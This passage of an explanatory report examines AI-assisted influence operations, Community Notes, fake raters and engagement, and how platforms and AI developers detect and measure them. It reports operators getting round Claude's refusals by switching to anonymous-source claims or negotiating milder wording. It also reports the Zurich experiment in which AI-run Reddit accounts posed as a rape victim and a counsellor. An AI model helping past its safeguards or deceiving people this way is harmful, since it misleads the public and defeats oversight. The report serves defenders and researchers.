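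Other operations have returned after longer gaps. Doppelganger resumed on Meta's platforms about two months after it stopped. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that was using ChatGPT again, along with other companies' AI tools, a year after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024. These cases show that networks can return within days or months, but not how often they do, because they include only returns that somebody noticed.

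### How Community Notes selects a note

In Community Notes, X's correction system, some volunteers write short notes with sources and others rate them. X shows a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain the calculation. A rating *r* is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". The software looks for the values that best fit all the ratings in this formula:

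*r* = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*

Here *μ* is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *iᵤ* is how generous the rater is, *fᵤ* is the rater's viewpoint and *fₙ* is the note's slant. The product *fᵤfₙ* is positive when the viewpoint and slant lean the same way, which accounts for people's habit of approving notes that suit their own side. The note's helpfulness, *iₙ*, is the approval that the other terms don't explain. Under the basic rule, X shows a note if *iₙ* is above 0.4 and *fₙ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

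Suppose *μ* is 0.2 and every rater is equally generous (*iᵤ* = 0) and has a viewpoint of either −0.8 or 0.8. One note gets "helpful" from all 80 raters on one side and "not helpful" from all 20 on the other. These ratings give the note a helpfulness of 0.3 and a slant of 0.625, so it stays hidden despite 80% approval. Another note gets "helpful" from 70% of raters on each side and "not helpful" from the rest. Its helpfulness is 0.5 and its slant is 0, so X shows it.

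The real software also pulls a note's score towards zero when the note has few ratings. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to appear.

### What notes achieve, and how late they arrive

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after X attached a note. In another, notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author deleted the post.

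The total effect depends on when the note arrives. If a post has already had 80% of the reposts it would ever get, a 46% cut in the remainder lowers the total by only 9%. For health-related notes, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median wait of six to seven hours for the note and another six to seven for a verdict. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours for notes published between 2021 and early 2025.

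Most notes are never published. In the same period, X published 8.3% of the notes volunteers submitted. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) reports that 87.9% of the health notes it examined never received enough votes for a verdict.

Users who are corrected don't seem to change their posting habits. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares users who wrote about 29,000 misleading posts that received a public note with users who wrote similar posts whose notes never appeared. It finds no detectable difference in how much misleading material the two groups posted later. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites research in which users with small followings often gained followers after receiving a note.

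### AI note writers

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that write notes. Each program first has to write 50 test notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a check for abuse, and a model predicts whether raters would find them helpful. After that, the program's daily allowance depends on its record:

hit rate = (helpful − unhelpful) / all notes

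A program may publish 50 notes a day if its hit rate is 10%, and 500 if it is 20%. The denominator of the hit rate includes notes still waiting for a verdict, except recent ones that few people have rated. Only humans rate the notes, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed.

The number of notes shown each day rose by 86% in the first year. In June 2026, one program run by the Community Notes team wrote 52% of the notes that X showed. Miller and colleagues found that 42% of posts with a published note had no human proposal and 30% had no AI proposal, so the AI writers mostly added coverage instead of replacing people.

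They also save some time, but they cannot start until users have flagged a post as possibly misleading. The median post was about three hours old when it reached the largest list of candidates, and volunteers then had to rate whatever the program wrote, a step that faster writing does not shorten.

An independent test suggests that AI-written notes are good. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage was smaller among raters with stronger views, especially on the right. But X showed a smaller share of the AI notes (13%) than of the human ones (18%), probably because the AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings.

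The AI writer had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. Li and Bakker suggest that it does best where authoritative sources exist, such as for medical claims. A newly fabricated video has no such source until somebody investigates it.

### Fake raters

An operator who controls enough raters can try to keep accurate notes from appearing. Truong and colleagues ran X's published software on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down notes they considered helpful, the software hid every helpful note and published only unhelpful ones. The software filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdict, but the bad raters were numerous enough to shift the verdict itself.

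Groups making up 5–20% of raters could suppress chosen notes while rating others honestly. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) shows that, in the core algorithm, coordinated raters can fake agreement between opposing sides. Its analysis leaves out the protections that X and Meta add against such groups.

Real raters may behave differently from simulated ones, and neither paper shows that anyone has taken over the live system. The danger is greatest for platforms with the cheapest accounts, because an operator needs many raters with a plausible history. Even when every rater was honest, the software hid more than 40% of helpful notes in simulations of this size.

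### Why a note does little against a false majority

Volunteers cannot correct a comment such as "I'm sick of paying for other people's computers", because it is an opinion. If forty invented residents post comments like it under one story, the deception is that the accounts do not belong to real residents, and volunteers cannot see the login records that would prove it.

Community Notes works best on a single popular post with a checkable claim, such as a fabricated video of a politician. With astroturfing, even a volunteer who guessed that the comments were coordinated would need a note on every one. Forty notes that each need at least ten ratings would take at least 400 ratings, for comments that few people will see individually. The platform itself therefore has to act on the accounts. It could also put a notice on the discussion saying that it has removed comments from a coordinated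 network.

### What AI developers can see

An AI developer may have evidence of intent that a platform lacks. In one of nine influence cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic found that a user in Kenya had asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 political tweets written to look like spontaneous comments by ordinary people. A platform would have seen only 50 differently worded posts, not the request to hide their coordination.

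Operators also reveal who they work for. Users at three Iranian propaganda institutions hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but named their employers and jobs in conversation with Claude. In another case, a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, and its standing instruction file listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended readers of its reports.

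Some operators use AI models to build the software that runs an influence operation. A Turkish company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a system for running about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysian voters. The system's dashboard let the operator choose how many artificial views each politician should get, and one request was for a million. Anthropic could not verify the dashboard's view counts.

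A developer can discover an influence operation through the work reports its operators write with a model, even if the developer never saw their posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian group that ran a supposed think tank in Latin America, the Social Research Center. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the group mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see the group create campaign material.

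The centre's local researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what they published was their own work. A platform that checked their accounts would have found real people, living where they said they did, posting text they had written themselves. OpenAI rated the operation in Category 5 of the six-step Breakout Scale, higher than any it had disrupted before.

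Such reports need careful reading, because staff have reason to exaggerate to their bosses. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes operatives' claim that news outlets had picked up their false stories. That claim is stronger when somebody can find the published stories. The user behind the "cyber special operations" reports made more modest claims. One report recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had more than 300 shares or comments.

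### What developers do about it

Developers ban the accounts, train their systems to recognise similar behaviour and share indicators, which are details such as web domains, account names and internet addresses that let another company find the same operation. In the case of the French agency behind 70 false news sites, Anthropic shared an identifier that tied all the sites to one operator and listed the X accounts paired with them.

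AI companies get leads from each other, from social platforms and from outside researchers. OpenAI told Anthropic about a returning actor, which led to the Kenyan case. OpenAI began investigating a Russian operation in Africa after a lead from Meta, and the research group All Eyes on Wagner tipped off Anthropic about a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic.

A few generated posts can lead investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) began with ChatGPT accounts used to write promotional posts for the "International Burke Institute". The institute's website, which the operators had not made with ChatGPT, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

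Refusals are a weaker obstacle than bans. When Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, which could have made them targets of the security forces, the user switched to claims from anonymous sources. The builder of the Malaysian system negotiated milder wording and continued.

Developers can also ban the wrong person. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a meaningful share of suspicious activity in a "gray zone", because a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent. Developers also see only part of an operation. Anthropic can no longer see an operation once its posts are live, and depends on platforms and outside researchers to learn whether anyone read them.

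### When the operator changes models

A banned operator can open another account. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news in Bengali, and Anthropic expects that person to try again. An operator can also move to an open-weight model, as many already have. The Chinese status reports described teams in one province testing DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, though OpenAI could not confirm this.

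Defenders may lose their best view of an operation after a ban if the operator switches to a model on private hardware, where nobody else can see the prompts. A developer that delays the ban may learn more about the network, but it also lets the operation continue. Sharing indicators with platforms before the ban provides some of the benefit of waiting without a long delay.

Bans still inconvenience operators somewhat. The Chinese user kept returning to ChatGPT to polish reports even though colleagues apparently had local models, and other operators put up with VPNs and foreign phone numbers to reach Claude. They presumably found the commercial models better or easier to use. As open-weight models improve, that advantage will matter less, and platforms will have to rely more on what the accounts do.

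### One suspected network at three levels of confidence

Imagine that sixty accounts, supposedly run by residents of different towns, are all posting comments against a new power station. The region votes on it in three weeks. Most of the comments are opinions.

Let *p* be the probability that an account belongs to a deceptive network, *B* the harm that a response prevents if it does, and *C* the harm that the response does if it doesn't. The response is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

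*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If the platform considers a wrongful removal nine times as harmful as a missed fake account, it should remove an account only when *p*, the probability that the account is fake, is above 90%. For a temporary cut in reach, it might consider the two harms equal, which gives a threshold of 50%. Asking for evidence that a person runs the account does much less harm, so 10% might be enough. These weights are judgements, and the platform should settle them before it knows which side the accounts support.

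Suppose the platform is **about 30% confident** that the accounts are part of a coordinated manipulation campaign. Their comments make similar points on the same evenings, and a detector flags half of them, but a residents' group whose members use chatbots could produce the same pattern. The platform should review the accounts' sign-up records and ask them to pass a human check, but it should not reduce their reach. If one of them posts a false figure about the power station, Community Notes can correct it.

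In this case, the platform has **about 70% confidence** because most of the accounts signed up over two days with phone numbers from the same bulk supplier, and they mainly like one another's comments. A campaign agency working openly for the residents might still be running them. The platform should stop recommending the comments, ignore the accounts' likes when it ranks posts, and hold any payments. It should tell the users and let them appeal. With the vote so close, these limits should end after a few days unless reviewers have found more evidence. Meanwhile, the platform can ask AI developers whether the account names match anything they have seen.

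Login records show that 52 of the accounts run from two devices in another country, and a developer confirms that one customer asked for comments by "ordinary residents" and listed many of the same account names. This evidence supports about 97% confidence that each account is part of the manipulation. The platform should remove the 52 together, keep their data for researchers and appeals, and share the indicators with other companies. One or two of the accounts could still belong to honest people, so the platform should notify every owner and have a person review any appeal.

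The other eight accounts have only repeated the network's arguments, and nothing connects them to the two devices. They may be real residents whom the campaign persuaded, so the platform should leave them up. It should then watch new sign-ups for the same devices and phone supplier until well after the vote, because the operator may return within days.

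## Testing whether the defences work

A platform's removal count can rise because the platform has become better at finding fake accounts, or because operators are creating more of them. Suppose operators create 100,000 fake accounts in one year and the platform catches 30%. The next year they create 200,000 and it catches 20%. Removals rise from 30,000 to 40,000, but the number of fake accounts left on the platform more than doubles, from 70,000 to 160,000.

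The number of suspensions can also fall for a good reason, such as sign-up checks that stop operators from opening accounts. X's 800 million suspensions in 2024 could therefore reflect very good or very poor enforcement.

### Better measures

Prevalence is the share of what users see that is fake. To estimate it, a platform draws a random sample, has reviewers investigate each item and counts the fakes. It should sample views rather than posts, so that a post with 150,000 views is more likely to be included than one with 57. If *p* is the share of fakes in a sample of *n* views, the margin of error is about

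±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 40 fakes in 20,000 views, the estimate is 0.2%, give or take 0.06 percentage points. A sample of that size would reveal a rise to 0.5% but could easily miss a fall to 0.15%. Even with sign-up and login records, the reviewers will miss some careful operators, so the true figure may be higher.

Time to removal can make a platform look more effective than it is if the figure covers only the accounts that the platform removed. If a platform catches half of an operation's accounts within a day and never finds the rest, its median time to removal is a day or less. A fairer method is to start with a set of accounts known to be fake and count how many are still active after a day, a week and a month.

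Views before removal measure exposure more directly than time online does. A fake video that reaches 500,000 people in two hours can do more harm than one that stays up for a month and reaches 50. The count should leave out views from fake accounts, which operators can buy cheaply.

Another measure is the operator's cost per post or like. Outsiders can partly track this cost through the prices of phone verification codes and fake engagement, although those prices also rise with demand.

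A platform also needs to know how often it punishes the wrong people. Suppose it suspends 10,000 accounts, 500 owners appeal and it reverses 200 of the suspensions. The reversals are 40% of appeals and 2% of suspensions. Neither figure is the error rate, because some wrongly suspended owners never appeal. To estimate that rate, the platform should have different reviewers re-examine a random sample of all its suspensions.

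### Buying fake engagement on seven platforms

Researchers can get a set of known fakes by buying them. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research body in Latvia, has run such tests since 2019. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest, which ran from September to November 2025. The researchers registered 28 fake accounts, published 126 non-political posts and ordered likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers. For about €252, they received more than 100,000 fake engagements from 30,011 accounts.

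The report also gives €252 as the cost of a separate advertising test, so one of the two figures may be wrong. Even at double the price, each fake engagement would have cost about half a cent.

The researchers counted how much of the engagement was still visible after four weeks and how many of the accounts had gone after five:

| Platform | Engagement left, 2020 | Engagement left, 2024 | Engagement left, 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
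|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 74% | 62% | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 97% | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| TikTok | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| VKontakte | No figure | 99% | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 97% | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 92% | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 55% |

For TikTok, the report's table and text give different figures, but either would be an improvement on 2024.

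VKontakte, a Russian network, removed nearly all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. Readers on both platforms would therefore still have seen inflated popularity. An audit that checked only account removals would have ranked VKontakte first.

The average share of accounts removed was about 20% in 2021, 14% in 2022 and 13% in 2024, then jumped to 50% in 2025. Without VKontakte, the 2025 average would be 43%. Sellers also delivered more slowly, completing about 96% of orders within 72 hours in 2024 and 76.5% in 2025. The researchers interpret the slowdown as a sign of better detection. The mix of platforms and sellers changed over the years, so the trend is approximate.

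User reports led to few removals. The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of those reported to it. X had removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. These two had already removed the most accounts on their own, so the remaining ones may have been harder to identify.

TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the results. When the researchers gave it a sample of the manipulated posts, it removed the fake activity from those but not from the rest. A platform's response to cases reported by a well-known organisation is therefore a poor guide to its routine work.

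The platforms ranked differently when the researchers tested advertising. They bought ready-made advertising accounts, ran ads on five platforms and ordered fake comments for them. None of the comments ordered for TikTok appeared within three days, and under 1% of those ordered for Facebook did. On Instagram, sellers delivered more than three times as many as the researchers had ordered. TikTok can evidently block fake comments in at least one part of its service.

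The report's warning about AI-written comments comes from a separate analysis by Cyabra, a company that studies fake accounts. Cyabra found that accounts from 2018–2023 mostly posted on their own pages, used many hashtags and promoted one another, while more recent ones reply to journalists, politicians and influencers with short AI-generated comments that fit the conversation. If that is typical, methods that look for dense clusters of accounts will find fewer fake accounts.

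Cyabra also examined the discussion after Russian drones entered Polish airspace in September 2025 and classified 22% of 3,622 profiles as inauthentic. The report gives no error rate for this classification. The researchers themselves compared AI-generated posts with manually written ones and found no consistent difference in how quickly fake engagement arrived.

The posts were non-political, so the test cannot show how platforms treat political manipulation. Platforms may watch election posts more closely, or may hesitate to act for fear of seeming partisan. But on every platform except Instagram, the researchers found some of the same accounts promoting political or military content, such as praise for China's armed forces.

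The purchases also tested only how platforms handle engagement for sale, which is cruder than a network of carefully written personas. Since the test included no genuine accounts, a platform that suspended everyone would have earned a perfect score for removals. Tests with planted fakes also need to measure how often platforms wrongly suspend genuine accounts.

### The covert test on Reddit

A team at the University of Zurich tested something much closer to a hidden persuasion campaign. On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, the team replied to 1,061 posts through accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary people. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary of its results, describes three versions of the test, to which it assigned posts at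 random:

- In the generic version, the models saw only the post.
- In the personalised version, another model first read up to 100 of the author's earlier posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
- In the community version, a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on past delta-winning comments wrote the replies.

For each post, the software wrote 16 replies and a model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments for harmful content. The accounts then posted the winners after a delay of at least ten minutes.

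The team discarded posts that their authors later deleted, which left 478. Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17%, and replies from a model trained to sound like the community 9%, compared with about 3% for human comments. The rates for personalised and generic replies are well within each other's margins of error, so profiling the author brought no clear benefit.

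These rates probably overstate how well AI could persuade people elsewhere. Users of r/changemyview volunteer to hear opposing arguments, and a delta records a change of view acknowledged at the time, which may not have lasted. More than half of the original posts also dropped out of the analysis. Some of the accounts claimed relevant personal experience, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). It is therefore impossible to tell from the results how much of the persuasion came from the arguments and how much from the invented identities.

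The team reported that no user raised concerns about AI during the four months. Ho (2025) reports that the moderators learned of the test only when the researchers told them, and informed the community in late April. But according to a report carried by Administrata, Reddit's spam filters had shadowbanned 21 of the 34 accounts (about 62%), hiding their posts from other users without telling the account owners. It is unclear how soon the filters acted or what triggered them.

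The university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the users whose opinions the team tried to change had not consented. The team had also inferred some users' personal characteristics and broken the community's rule against AI-generated comments. Reddit called the test "improper and highly unethical". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, described it as one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They later abandoned the study, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

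The moderators cited OpenAI's study of persuasion, which used an offline archive of the same community, as an acceptable approach. A platform can't use an archive to test whether it would catch live accounts, but it can plant its own accounts in a closed group of users who have agreed to take part.

### Grading how far an operation spreads

The usual tool for comparing real operations comes from Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper for the Brookings Institution. It has six categories:

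| Category | What happens to the operation's material |
|---|---|
| 1 | It stays in one community on one platform |
| 2 | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media amplify it |
| 5 | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| 6 | It prompts a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

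The scale relies on evidence that outsiders can see as soon as posts appear, so investigators can compare operations quickly. But it grades operations by where their material spreads rather than by how many people it reaches. OpenAI placed an operation defending Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged cult leader, at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites in Argentina had published some of its articles. Yet the operation's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. OpenAI found no mainstream outlet amplifying the Rybar network's material, so it put that network only at the top of Category 3, although Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers.

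*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that aim to go viral but underrates those that build relationships within a community. A persona that spends a year befriending 200 members of a local group, for example, might never leave Category 1. Anthropic had raised the same problem in 2025, after finding a commercial service that ran fake personas for political clients.

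Reach can also be a misleading measure of harassment. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* concedes that the Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi attracted little engagement but argues that engagement is not what matters, because an operation that aims to frighten a dissident into silence only needs to reach that person.

Even a very large audience doesn't prove that a post changed anyone's mind, because viewers may already agree with it, disbelieve it or scroll past. To measure an effect on opinion, researchers need to compare people who saw the material with similar people who did not. That is difficult on a live platform, because its ranking software shows political posts mainly to people already interested in them. The Zurich team partly solved this problem by assigning its replies at random, but to do so it experimented on people without their consent.

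### The Russian bots that seemed to fall silent

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X soon claimed that the strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. Six of those posts drew 6.3 million views between them, according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*.

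Their main evidence was a genuine chart from Cloudflare, which provides web infrastructure. The chart showed that by 11 October, Yandex's automated traffic was down more than 99% from a recent high. Most of that traffic comes from the program that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and the chart does not count social media accounts. One popular version placed Reform UK's logo beside the chart, which contains no data on the party.

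Graphika checked the claim against the communities it already tracked. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts in AfD-related communities published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. Over the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38%. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities, which the viral posts had not mentioned. The monitoring company LetsData separately found that Russia-linked bot networks had kept to their usual weekly pattern of activity (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*).

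Graphika's figures rule out a collapse in these communities but not a small change. If 20 Russian-run accounts had stopped posting, the drop might not have stood out from normal variation. The figures also don't show how many of the 1,022 accounts were fake.

Many people nevertheless said that social media felt more pleasant, with fewer hostile replies. *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* (DiResta, 2026) contrasts these impressions with measurements of what had changed. A user who has just read that the bots are gone will probably notice a quiet evening and take it as confirmation. This bias could also mislead a platform that judged its defences by users' complaints about bots.

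### What outside researchers can obtain

Checks like Graphika's depend on data that most researchers no longer have. X ended free academic access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024, as Boutopoulou (2026) describes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*.

The EU's Digital Services Act restores some of researchers' access to the largest platforms. Reddit has been in that group since August, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026). Under Article 40 of the Act, researchers can apply directly to a platform for public data, but they must become "vetted researchers" to get data that is not public. The route for vetted researchers opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Qualified researchers now have free rein to request access to data* (2025).

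National regulators decide who qualifies for vetted access. According to European Commission guidance (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study serious risks to the EU or the measures against them, and publish their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* adds that they must first consider whether public data would be enough. A journalist without an academic post would not qualify, and a study concerned only with American voters might not either.

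Vetted access has started slowly. By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Act also never defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering anonymised totals in predefined sets. Such totals could help researchers estimate prevalence, but would not help them find accounts that act together.

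Anyone can read the largest platforms' yearly risk assessments and the outside audits of them. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a public library where people can search these documents with an AI assistant. Companies' voluntary reports are less complete. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that X had published nothing on enforcement since its figures for 2024, and that Meta reported removals of fake accounts for Facebook but not for Instagram.

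### A checklist for an auditor

1. Ask for prevalence by language and country, with the sample size and the instructions that reviewers followed. Have independent reviewers judge part of the sample again, with access to login records.

2. Plant known fakes with the company's permission, but don't warn the enforcement team. Check after a day, a week and a month how many accounts remain and, separately, how much of their engagement is still visible.

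3. Include genuine accounts that resemble the fakes, such as union members posting a shared message, and count how many the platform restricts.

4. Report half of the planted fakes through the ordinary user form and leave the other half alone. The difference shows what user reports add to routine detection.

5. Upload marked AI images and videos from several generators, as the labelling audits did, and check whether users can see a label without opening a menu.

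6. Track the prices of phone codes and fake engagement for at least a year, and compare them with prices on similar platforms to separate the effect of enforcement from changes in demand.

7. Draw a random sample of removals, suspensions and cuts in reach, including cases in which nobody appealed. Have new reviewers decide them again, and compare error rates across languages and political groups.

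8. For each network that the platform removed, request the number of views by genuine users before removal, the Breakout Scale category and the evidence for both. Reject any claim about changed opinions that has no comparison group.

9. Compare every reported rise or fall with normal weekly variation, and confirm that the figure measures the thing in the claim.

10. List the data that the company refused to provide. If the missing records could change a conclusion, mark that conclusion as unverified.
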